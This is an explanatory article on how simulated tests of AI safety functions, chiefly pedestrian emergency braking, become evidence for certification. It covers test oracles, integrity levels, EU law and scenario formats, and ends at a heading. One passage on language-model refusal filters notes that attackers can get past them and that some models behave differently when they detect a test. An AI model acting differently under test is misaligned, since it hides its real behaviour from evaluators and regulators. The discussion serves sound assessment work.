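# Verifying and Validating AI Safety Functions in Virtual Test Environments

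## How a simulated test becomes evidence for a certificate

An AI safety function is something an AI system does to prevent a particular harm or make it less likely. For example, a camera system may stop a robot arm when a person comes near, or software may brake a car for a pedestrian. Legal definitions of the term vary. Manufacturers of vehicles and many other machines need a certificate before they may sell their products, and to get one they must produce evidence that the safety function works. A growing share of that evidence comes from virtual test environments, which consist of a simulator, its models and scenarios, and the interfaces that connect it to the function under test.

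Physical testing alone is impractical, mostly because it would take too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a survey of 235 studies, puts the driving needed to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometres. One vehicle driving at 40 km/h day and night would need about 285 years to cover the first hundred million, and a software update may require new evidence. *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios* (Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann, 2023) notes that road tests are also expensive and can endanger other people. Nor are road tests guaranteed to include the conditions of interest, such as a cyclist on the road in the rain. In a simulator, engineers can set the conditions, repeat them and run many tests at once.

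Every simulator only approximates the world. If it is more benign than reality, faults go unnoticed. If it is harsher, engineers spend their time on defects that exist only in the simulator. The first error is more dangerous because it leads to false passes, which are tests that the function passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

### One test from start to finish

A hypothetical delivery vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h. Its camera sends twenty images a second to a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The network must detect pedestrians and trigger emergency braking.

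A test of this function starts with a scenario, a description of how a situation unfolds over time, with parameters that engineers can vary. Dahmen and colleagues built a toolchain, the software that generates, runs, evaluates and records such tests. Engineers first write an abstract scenario, which describes the setting, the road users and what they do. They then give each parameter a range, and software picks a value from each range to produce a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. In one concrete scenario, the delivery vehicle might be travelling at 40 km/h on a dry street in daylight when a pedestrian walks out at 5 km/h from behind a parked van 12.5 m ahead.

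The simulator then works in small time steps. At each step, it computes the image that the camera would record and passes it to the network. The network returns a box around anything it classes as a pedestrian, with a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the software issues a braking command. A model of the vehicle turns the command into a new speed and position. The simulator computes the next image from the new position, and the cycle repeats until the vehicle has stopped or hit the pedestrian.

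The outcome is easy to calculate by hand. A speed of 40 km/h is 11.1 m/s. Suppose the brakes take effect 0.4 s after the pedestrian appears and then slow the vehicle at 8 m/s². The vehicle covers 11.1 × 0.4 = 4.4 m before braking and 11.1² / (2 × 8) = 7.7 m while braking, a little under 12.2 m in all. It stops about 30 cm short of the pedestrian.

A test oracle, the rule or program that decides whether the function passed, compares this outcome with the criterion. Here the criterion is that the vehicle does not touch the pedestrian, so the function passes. Finally, the toolchain stores a record. Dahmen and colleagues keep each run in a database so that they can replay the simulation, and a program classifies the runs automatically, for example by marking any run with a collision as unsafe.

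Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a real counterpart to the invented vehicle and documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When a simulated radar picks up an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network estimates whether the image is too unlike the training images to trust, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections such as flying pedestrians. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

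The team deliberately designed SMIRK for easy conditions, called its operational design domain: a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, no other traffic, at most 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The team scripted 38 scenarios. In 25 of them, a pedestrian is on a collision course and SMIRK must brake. In the other 13, the object is a cone, a cube or another plain shape, and SMIRK must not brake. The toolchain records seven quantities for each set of runs, including the time and distance at which braking began, whether there was a collision, and the speed at impact. The safety evidence for even this modest system came to 34 separate items.

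### Checking the function and checking the simulator

Verification means checking that something meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it is adequate for its intended use in the real world. Both apply to the simulator as well as the braking function, so a phrase like "validated in simulation" is easy to misread.

SMIRK's specification limits how often it may miss pedestrians. Within 50 m, the false negative rate must not exceed 7%, which testers verify by counting misses. But the specification covers only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK could meet every requirement and still drive over somebody who had fallen. Validation checks whether the specification omits something that matters on real roads. ISO 21448, an automotive standard on hazards that can arise even when no component has malfunctioned, divides the work in a similar way. As Borg and colleagues summarise it,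 developers verify the system against known hazardous scenarios and validate it by looking for unknown ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives separate definitions of verification and validation for the simulator. Verifying a simulation model means determining how far it complies with its own requirements and specifications. Engineers look for flaws in the code and estimate rounding and other numerical errors. Validating the model means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use, which requires physical measurements. In the braking example, verification would catch a simulator that produced a braking distance of 7.2 m from equations that give 7.7 m. Validation would catch one that correctly computed 7.7 m when the real vehicle, with its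 actual tyres, needs 9 m.

### What is real in a virtual test

The test of the delivery vehicle was a closed-loop test, in which the network's output changed what happened next. When the vehicle braked, the next image came from a different place on the street than it would have if the vehicle had kept its speed. An open-loop test lacks this feedback. For example, engineers might play a recorded drive to the network and note when it would have braked, but its output would not change the images that follow.

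Open-loop tests are useful for checking the network on its own, but their scores may not reflect what matters on the road. Borg and colleagues, for example, score a detection by dividing the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and they count anything below 0.5 as a false detection. In one image, the network found the pedestrian but drew too small a box, which scored 0.3. This counted as an error, even though braking would have been right if the pedestrian had been on a collision course.

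Tests also differ in how much of the real product takes part. Engineers use four labels, here applied to the delivery vehicle:

| Test type | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing that will go into the vehicle; engineers try out a model of the braking logic, perhaps with a simple rule in place of the network | The braking logic, the vehicle, the camera, the street and the pedestrian |
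| Software-in-the-loop | The braking software and the trained network, running on an ordinary computer | The on-board computer, the rest of the vehicle, the camera, the street and the pedestrian |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The on-board computer with the final software | The signals that reach the computer, and the vehicle, street and pedestrian behind them |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The complete vehicle, on a test track or test bed | The pedestrian and some or all of the surroundings |

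SMIRK's tests belong in the second row. Tests of this kind can reveal that a network fails to detect children, but engineers can't reliably use them to predict how long the vehicle's own computer will take to process an image. For that, they need the tests in the third row.

Labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" don't fully specify which parts of a test are simulated. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, software may add a pedestrian to camera footage of a real track, or it may generate the whole image. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe each experiment by six components, any of which can be real or simulated: the road and its environmental conditions, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's position, the vehicle's physical motion, and the computer with its driving software. This description is more useful to an assessor because a test can give physical evidence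 only about the components that were physical.

### What a certificate is

Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection or review of documents, that a product meets its requirements. In certification, a body independent of the manufacturer decides whether the product meets them and puts its decision in writing. For some products, EU law gives this task to a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the purpose. Vehicles go through type approval, in which a public approval authority assesses one type of vehicle or system and issues a certificate that covers every vehicle the manufacturer builds to that type.

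The EU regulation of 2022 would apply to the delivery vehicle if it drove itself within a predefined area or along a fixed route. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the system. The certificate records the operational design domain, the maximum speed and the identity of the software. Simulation may contribute to the approval tests, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and where pedestrians belong to the vehicle's domain, one of these has a dummy pedestrian cross the lane at 5 km/h. (The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026; the definitions above are those of the original text.)

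Rules outside the EU are moving the same way. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website on vehicle rules, lists as number 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their case through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

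### The argument and its six premises

A simulated pass reaches the authority as one piece of evidence in a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, treats a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence behind it and a stated context around it, for the claim that a system is safe. The evidence does not speak for itself. Somebody has to argue from "it passed these tests" to "it is safe enough for this use", and for simulated tests the argument needs six premises:

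1. The manufacturer has stated the function and its pass criterion precisely. "Brakes for pedestrians" is too vague for an oracle to judge.
2. The tests represent the operational design domain. If the vehicle also delivers at dusk in the rain, dry streets at noon are not enough.
3. The virtual test environment is credible for this use. There are good grounds for trusting it with pedestrians and emergency braking, whatever its merits for other purposes.
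4. The verdicts would be the same in reality.
5. The choice and number of tests support the claimed failure rate. Scenarios that engineers picked in order to provoke failures, as Lambertenghi and colleagues warn, do not directly reveal how often such situations occur on the road.
6. The tools worked correctly, and the tested version is the one on sale. A faulty oracle can pass a collision, and a retrained network is a different network.

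Therefore the results may support a certificate. "May support" is as strong as the conclusion gets, since the law requires physical tests as well.

The argument needs all six premises, and strong support for one does not make up for weak support for another. Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each premise and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 74% sure that all six hold (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Real doubts are rarely independent, so this figure is a rough guide.

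Premise 3 concerns what the manufacturer has good reason to believe, and premise 4 concerns what is true, so one can hold without the other. Suppose the manufacturer of the delivery vehicle did twenty paired runs, each pairing one simulation of a scenario with one track test of the same scenario. The pedestrian always appeared at least 15 m ahead, and the vehicle always stopped in time, both in simulation and on the track. The manufacturer then ran the 12.5 m scenario only in simulation, and the vehicle passed with 30 cm to spare.

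But real images of a half-hidden pedestrian are blurrier than the simulated ones, and on the road the network needs two more images before its score crosses the threshold. Two images take 0.1 s, in which the vehicle travels another 1.1 m, so it now needs 13.3 m to stop. It still stops in time for a pedestrian 15 m away, so that verdict doesn't change, but it hits a pedestrian 12.5 m away at about 13 km/h.

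An assessor might fairly object that twenty runs, none of them close to the limit, were too little evidence for trust, and that premise 3 was therefore doubtful too. Better evidence would have made the error less likely but would not have ruled it out. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the general point that a small timing discrepancy can change a verdict near a braking threshold. Repeating the simulated test would not have helped, because repetition reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. The missing tenth of a second is in every run, so all of the runs would have passed even if the scenario had been repeated ten thousand times.

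## What an AI safety function is and when it has passed

For the first premise of the safety argument to hold, engineers must turn "brakes for pedestrians" into a rule that a program can apply to a simulated run without human interpretation. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which situations the function must handle and what counts as a failure.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as the one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, repeats that standard's definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state for a piece of equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Here the equipment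 is the delivery vehicle, the hazardous event is a collision with a pedestrian who crosses its path, and the safe state is standing still short of the pedestrian. Failures can be counted only once the event has been specified. Software that makes driving "safer" in general may be worth having, but nobody could work out how often it had failed.

A safety function is only one way to reduce a risk. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. If the manufacturer limited the vehicle's speed to 20 km/h, the vehicle would stop in about 4.2 m instead of 12.2 m, and the braking function would have much less risk to reduce.

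Engineers who apply IEC 61508 give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The more risk the function has to remove, the higher its level and the fewer dangerous failures it may have:

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure each time | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
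| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the manufacturer of the delivery vehicle permits at most 1 failure in 1,000 hazardous crossings (an invented figure). A crossing is hazardous when the vehicle would hit the pedestrian if it kept its speed, but could stop in time if its brakes took effect within 0.4 s of the pedestrian coming into view.

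By the middle column, this target lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But if each vehicle drives 2,500 hours a year and meets a hazardous crossing every 500 hours, it needs the function only five times a year, so the right-hand column applies. One failure in 1,000 crossings is then 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is only SIL 1. In a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, the same target would permit five collisions a year. The public and its regulators have to decide whether that is tolerable, because testing cannot determine it.

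The bands also don't fit a neural network well. They work best for random hardware failures, such as a resistor that burns out at an unpredictable moment. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, and only a change to the design or to how the system is made or used will remove it. If the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge, it will miss them again whenever it receives the same images. Whether it meets a target of 1 in 1,000 therefore depends partly on how often the situations it gets wrong occur on the road. Carmakers use a different scale, levels A to D of the automotive standard ISO 26262, but it doesn't solve this problem.

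### What EU law counts as a safety function

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changed the definition of "safety component" in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The term helps determine which AI systems are high-risk. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A component also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

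Recital 7, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, narrows the purpose-based half of this definition. The system's provider determines its intended purpose. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or the non-safety side of quality control have no safety function. An AI system also does not gain a safety function merely by operating inside a product that EU safety law covers. New paragraphs in Article 6 contain a similar exclusion, but a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

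That restriction stops providers from escaping the rules by relabelling. For example, a manufacturer that described emergency braking as a comfort feature would still have to follow the rules, because people get hurt when emergency braking fails.

The EU definition is too loose for writing tests because it requires neither a specific hazardous event nor a safe state. It is used to decide whether certain legal duties apply. This matters less for road vehicles than for many other products, because the AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to type-approval law and applies only a few of its own articles to them.

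### Three uses of AI, and a standard still in draft

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. Engineers can build AI into a safety function, as in the delivery vehicle. They can use a conventional safety function to protect people from a machine that AI controls. Or they can use AI to design safety functions, which may contain no AI.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of TR 5469, also gives an example classification scheme. Its usage levels run from A1, where AI in a safety-relevant system can make decisions automatically, to D, where engineers have separated the AI so well that it can't affect the safety function. The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and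 for class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. The braking network is at level A1, and its manufacturer has to show that it belongs in class II.

Existing standards give the manufacturer little help with this. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 itself is informative and sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill the gap. Part 1 will contain the requirements and is described in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (an entry in the German standards body's project list). Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* (a notice from the British standards body). Worked examples will be in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*,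 which was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508, on which BSI invited comments, applies to class II software only in combination with the new specification, TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for that edition. Until then the second edition remains in force, and a manufacturer with a class II network has to agree with its assessor on which additional methods to use.

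### Hard cases

A camera that guards a robot cell clearly qualifies under both definitions. The arm stops when the network detects a person in the camera image. The hazardous event is the moving arm striking a person, and the safe state is a stationary arm. The camera still qualifies if it also counts finished parts, because the EU exclusion covers only systems used solely for such purposes.

Lane keeping is harder to classify. A feature that keeps the car centred in its lane to make long drives less tiring has no specific hazardous event to prevent, so it isn't a safety function. But if it fails, it may steer the car into oncoming traffic, which makes it a safety component under the other half of Article 3(14). A functional safety engineer would treat the feature as a source of risk, and whatever limits its steering force or lets the driver override it as the safety function. An emergency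 system that intervenes only when the car is about to leave the road is a safety function, even if it uses the same camera and network.

A conventional light curtain, which cuts power to an AI-controlled machine when somebody walks through the beam, is a safety function with no AI in it. Engineers can verify it by ordinary methods as long as it works whatever the AI does. That condition is easy to break by accident. Engineers place the curtain far enough from the machine for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. If an AI controller learns to move the arm faster, the arm takes longer to stop and the old distance may be too short. The AI is then no longer separate from the safety function, and level D is the wrong classification.

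An AI that monitors another AI is a safety function if its purpose is to prevent harm from the other's mistakes. The open-source braking system SMIRK has such a monitor, a network that rejects images too unlike the training images. The amended EU definition explicitly includes components that fulfil a safety function for an AI system. A monitor contributes less if it fails on the same occasions as the system it monitors. If a braking network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the monitor catches 99 of every 100 misses, together they fail for 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if both were trained on the same images and have the same blind spots, the monitor may catch none of the misses, leaving the failure rate at 1 in 100.

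The refusal filter of a language model, which blocks harmful requests such as how to make a nerve agent, is the most doubtful case. Its purpose is to prevent harm to people, so it arguably satisfies the EU wording, although this alone doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk. The functional safety definition fits poorly because there is no machine to bring into a safe state, and harm occurs only if somebody later acts on the answer. The main problem is that the failure rate depends on who is trying to bypass the filter. A filter that fails once in 1,000 requests from ordinary users may fail far more often against a persistent attacker. Some language models also behave differently when they detect a test. Testers can still treat the filter as a safety function if they name a narrow event, such as the model giving usable synthesis instructions, but the measured failure rate would apply only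 to attackers like those in the test.

### Why nobody can fully specify a learned function

Conventional safety software has a specification that links inputs to outputs. For example, "if the pressure exceeds 10 bar, open the valve" covers every possible pressure. AI-based software lacks such a specification. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026), a paper on the official approval of AI safety components, calls this the "semantic gap".

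The reason is the size of the input space. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No engineer can write a rule that sorts these into images with and without a pedestrian. Engineers can describe the task in words and collect labelled examples, but the network has to learn from those examples how to distinguish the two kinds of image.

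According to TR 5469, the training data take the place of a formal specification, so testers can't trace a particular behaviour back to an individual requirement. They also can't examine one safety measure at a time. If engineers add images of children at dusk to correct one weakness, the retrained network may treat cyclists differently as well. A vague specification also makes it unclear what level of safety is tolerable, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification.

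Testers cannot assume that a network which recognises one adult in a raincoat will recognise the next. Driving examiners make this assumption about learner drivers, which is why they can manage without a pixel-by-pixel definition of a pedestrian.

### Measurable requirements instead

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies both to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. Manufacturers carry out the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle under other standards, then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the AI.

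Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a summary by a simulation software vendor, describes the derivation as both top-down and bottom-up. Engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements until they reach the AI component, and work up from properties such as robustness and generalisation by deciding which matter for the task. They then set measurable thresholds. They also define the input space more closely and limit how often the AI may produce inadequate outputs.

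For the delivery vehicle, the top-down derivation might start with the pedestrian who appears 12.5 m ahead. Braking from 40 km/h takes 7.7 m, which leaves 4.8 m, or 0.43 s of travel at full speed. If the on-board computer and the brakes need 0.2 s of this, the network has time for four images at twenty a second, with 0.03 s to spare. The manufacturer could therefore require the network to report a pedestrian within four images in dry daylight when at least half of the pedestrian's body is visible. The network may fail to do so in at most 0.8 of every 1,000 hazardous crossings. The remaining 0.2 allows for failures of the computer and the brakes.

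The requirement is set per crossing because an average over images can be misleading. SMIRK's specification allows the network to miss pedestrians up to 7% of the time within 50 m. Successive images show the same person in the same coat and light, so the misses are not independent. If they were, the chance of missing the same pedestrian four times in a row would be 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000, far better than the target. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 500 looks so unusual that the network never detects them. The average miss rate could still be well under 7%, but the vehicle would fail in at least 2 of every 1,000 crossings, twice what the target permits.

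Locherer and colleagues propose an indicator that takes this into account. While a person-detection system is operating, they suggest counting missed detections in successive images and treating, for example, more than five in a row as a sign that the safety argument no longer holds. (At twenty images a second, even five misses would be too many for the 12.5 m scenario.) They also acknowledge that turning a safety requirement into a measurable property of a model is very difficult.

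ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply the thresholds. Because applications range from engine control to pedestrian detection and the technology is changing so fast, ISO judged that detailed requirements were impossible and concentrated on principles for an argument specific to each project. That is reasonable for a document with such a broad scope, but two manufacturers can follow it faithfully and arrive at different thresholds. The assessor then has to judge whether each threshold is justified. A revision is under way. In February, ISO (2026) listed proposals for a new two-part version, with definitions and concepts in one part and general requirements in the other.

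### Turning the requirement into a test oracle

Besides a requirement for the network, engineers need a test oracle to determine whether the vehicle passed a given run. Many write their oracles in signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004 as a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time.

Let d(t) be the distance at time t, measured along the road, from the vehicle's front bumper to the line on which the pedestrian is walking. It is positive while the vehicle is short of the line and negative once the vehicle has crossed it. Let T be the time that the pedestrian needs to cross the lane, here 3 s. The requirement is then:

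`G[0,T] (d(t) > 0)`

The operator G stands for "globally", or "always", so the vehicle must stay short of the pedestrian's line at every moment from 0 to T.

The formula is either true or false for a given run, but engineers can also calculate a robustness value, which measures how much the run satisfied or violated it. For "d(t) > 0", the value at each moment is d(t). For "always", it is the lowest value in the period, because a single violation breaks the rule. A positive value means the run passed, and a negative value means it failed.

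In the run from the previous section, the brakes took effect after 0.4 s and the vehicle needed 12.16 m to stop. The lowest value of d(t) was 12.5 − 12.16 = 0.34 m. In the variant where the network needed two more images, the brakes took effect after 0.5 s and the stopping distance was 13.27 m, so the lowest value was 12.5 − 13.27 = −0.77 m. (To calculate it, the simulator has to let the vehicle continue past the point of contact.) A cautious manufacturer might require the vehicle to stop at least half a metre short, in which case the condition becomes d(t) > 0.5:

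| Brakes take effect after | Robustness if d(t) must exceed 0 | Robustness if d(t) must exceed 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | +0.34 m (pass) | −0.16 m (fail) |
| 0.5 s | −0.77 m (fail) | −1.27 m (fail) |

The same driving passes under one criterion and fails under the other, so a pass rate means little to an assessor who doesn't know the formula. The robustness value is also more informative than the verdict, because it shows the margin. If the simulator's stopping distances may be wrong by a metre, a pass by 0.34 m is unreliable, but a pass by 5 m is not. Search programs also use these values to guide the search towards scenarios in which the function fails.

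Engineers could write the requirement about the reaction instead of the outcome. The operator F, for "eventually", expresses a deadline. If b(t) is the strength of braking in m/s² and r = 0.4 s, the formula `F[0,r] (b(t) > 7)` requires the vehicle to brake at more than 7 m/s² within 0.4 s of the pedestrian's appearance. This helps to locate a fault, because it separates slow detection from weak brakes. But it is too rigid as a pass criterion, because a vehicle that brakes 0.5 s after a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead would fail even though it stops with more than 16 m to spare.

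The oracle can record a failure when nobody is in danger. For example, if a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the vehicle is only 2 m away, the vehicle may have driven past before the pedestrian reaches its path, but d(t) still becomes negative. This isn't a hazardous crossing under the definition above, so the toolchain must filter out such runs before it counts failures. How many passed runs are needed to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 is a separate, statistical question.

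### Braking when nobody is there

A vehicle that never moves would meet the target perfectly. So would one that brakes hard at every shadow, until a lorry ran into the back of it. The oracle therefore needs a second criterion for runs that contain no reason to brake, just as SMIRK's testers included cones and cubes for which it had to keep going. It could be:

`G[0,T] (b(t) < 3)`

This permits the vehicle to slow down but not to brake harder than 3 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow, the robustness is 3 − 8 = −5 m/s². If it slows at 1 m/s², the robustness is +2 m/s². These values are in m/s² and the others are in metres, so engineers have to rescale them before combining the two into one score.

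The two kinds of error also need different denominators. Missed pedestrians are counted per hazardous crossing, but unnecessary braking can happen at any time, so it makes more sense to count it per kilometre. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one instance of unnecessary braking in 10,000 km. At 40 km/h that distance takes 250 hours, in which the network processes 18 million images. If one false alarm were enough to trigger the brakes, the network could produce no more than one in 18 million images.

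The vehicle will brake for fewer false alarms if it waits until the network has reported a pedestrian in three successive images. But it then also waits for two more images when the pedestrian is real. This adds 0.1 s, the same delay that turned +0.34 m into −0.77 m. A manufacturer's report shows this trade-off only if it includes both missed pedestrians and false alarms.

It can be hard to decide whether braking was unnecessary. For example, a scenario may script a pedestrian to walk briskly towards the kerb and stop at the last moment. The vehicle can't predict the stop, so an oracle that judges with hindsight would penalise braking that most people would call prudent. Testers can either set a more lenient limit for such scenarios or judge the vehicle only by what it could have observed at the time.

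### Fixed thresholds and model drivers

"No contact" is a fixed threshold, the same in every scenario to which it applies. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, similarly requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. Such thresholds are easy to check and hard to dispute, but some collisions are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h, braking alone takes 7.7 m, which leaves even an excellent network almost no time to react. Regulators therefore have to add conditions, such as the pedestrian being in full view. Manufacturers may also tune their systems to the published values, so that a vehicle which reliably stops for a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h does worse with one jogging at 10 km/h.

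Regulation 157 also provides a model of a competent and careful human driver for scenarios in which another vehicle cuts into the lane. Once the other vehicle has visibly begun to move over, the model driver takes 0.4 s to assess the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Testers simulate the model driver in the same scenario as the automated system, which must avoid any collision that the model driver avoids. This approach adapts to every combination of speeds and distances without a list of exceptions, and the public can easily understand the idea that a machine should do at least as well as a careful person.

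A standard based on human reaction times is too lenient for a machine that can react in a third of the time. Applying the model to the delivery vehicle, a use it wasn't designed for, shows this. In the 1.15 s before the model driver starts to brake, a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 12.8 m. The model driver would therefore hit the pedestrian 12.5 m ahead before braking, and would need about 24 m to stop. By this standard, the run with a robustness of −0.77 m isn't a failure, although a slightly faster reaction would have prevented the collision.

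In another respect, the model performs worse than a careful human driver, who slows down for a parked van on a street full of shoppers before anybody appears. The model driver slows down only after someone appears. A later amendment to Regulation 157 added a second model that starts to slow down before the situation becomes critical. Choosing between the two models, or setting their reaction times, means deciding what kind of human driver the machine has to match, and regulators can reasonably disagree about that.

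The definition of a hazardous crossing is a compromise between the two approaches. Like the model-driver approach, it excludes collisions that nobody could have prevented, but it uses the reaction time of a good machine. The reaction time of 0.4 s and the braking strength of 8 m/s² must be fixed in advance. If manufacturers could substitute their own vehicles' values, a vehicle with a slower computer or weaker brakes would face an easier test, because fewer crossings would count as hazardous.

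## Operating domain, scenarios and coverage

A test oracle can evaluate any run, but the manufacturer still has to choose the runs. The second premise of the safety argument is that these runs represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. To support this, engineers describe those conditions, turn them into scenarios and measure how much of the resulting set the tests cover.

### The domain, the road and the training data

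The manufacturer states the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* quotes the short UN definition, which covers the conditions under which a feature of an automated driving system "is designed to operate". The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), compared several official definitions. They list conditions such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day, and some include the phrase "but not limited to", so a manufacturer can't treat the definition as a complete checklist. ISO 34503 adds more structure by sorting operating conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other road users).

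The delivery vehicle's domain might be the streets of one town with speed limits up to 40 km/h, between dawn and dusk, in rain of up to 9 mm/h, with pedestrians and cyclists present and no snow on the ground.

The conditions a vehicle actually meets differ from those in its design domain. If a cloudburst brings 15 mm/h of rain during a delivery, the vehicle has to detect that it has left its domain and stop somewhere safe. It may also meet things inside the domain that nobody thought of, such as a stilt walker in a street parade. The domain also doesn't specify how often its conditions occur. VVM (2023), a German research project on automated driving in cities, therefore makes separate arguments that its scenarios cover the design domain and that they cover the operational domain, meaning the vehicle's real surroundings.

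The training data form another set. Suppose rain is inside the domain and falls during 10% of the vehicle's driving, but appears in only 1% of the training images. The network may then be poorly trained for conditions the domain includes. If snow is outside the domain, training on ten thousand images of snow would not bring it inside. When a manufacturer reports that a vehicle was within its domain at the time of an accident, an assessor still doesn't know whether the network had been trained on similar conditions.

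### One crossing at different levels of detail

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for automated driving on motorways and similar roads, mentions functional, abstract, logical and concrete scenarios. A functional scenario is described in plain words, such as "A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van into the path of the delivery vehicle." An abstract scenario expresses the same content formally so that software can process it, but still without numbers. A logical scenario adds a range for each parameter, sometimes with a statistical distribution, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

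| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle | 4 to 40 km/h, in steps of 4 | 40 km/h |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 2.5 to 25 m, in steps of 2.5 | 12.5 m |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 1 to 10 km/h, in steps of 1 | 5 km/h |
| Height of the pedestrian | 1.0 to 1.9 m, in steps of 0.1 | 1.7 m |
| Brightness | 10 levels, from dusk to full sun | Full sun |
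| Rain | 0 to 9 mm/h, in steps of 1 | 0 mm/h |

The functional scenario covers far more cases than the logical one. A wheelchair user or a person carrying a ladder fits the written description, but no combination of values in the table produces either. Engineers lose these cases when they choose the parameters, before testing begins.

To run the concrete scenario, a simulator needs it as a file. ASAM, a standards body for automotive software, publishes two widely used formats. An OpenDRIVE file describes the road itself: the line it follows, the widths of its lanes, its slopes, markings and signs. An OpenSCENARIO file describes what happens on it. In the XML version of the format, the file for this crossing would contain:

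- the parameters and their values;
- a reference to the OpenDRIVE file;
- the participants, here the delivery vehicle, the van and the pedestrian;
- their starting positions and speeds, and the weather;
- events, each with a trigger and an action, such as "when the vehicle is 12.5 m away, the pedestrian steps out at 5 km/h";
- a condition that ends the run.

Two simulators can read this file correctly and still produce different runs. The file may specify 5 mm/h of rain, but each simulator renders rain differently and uses its own pedestrian model. Timing can also differ, because a simulator checks the trigger only once per time step. At 40 km/h, a simulator with 0.01 s steps releases the pedestrian up to 0.11 m late, and one with 0.05 s steps up to 0.56 m late. The vehicle had only 0.34 m to spare in this scenario, so it will pass in the first simulator and may fail in the second. An error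 of half a metre is too large here to meet ISO 34502's requirement that results be repeatable and reproducible "within reasonable tolerances".

### From scenario to test case

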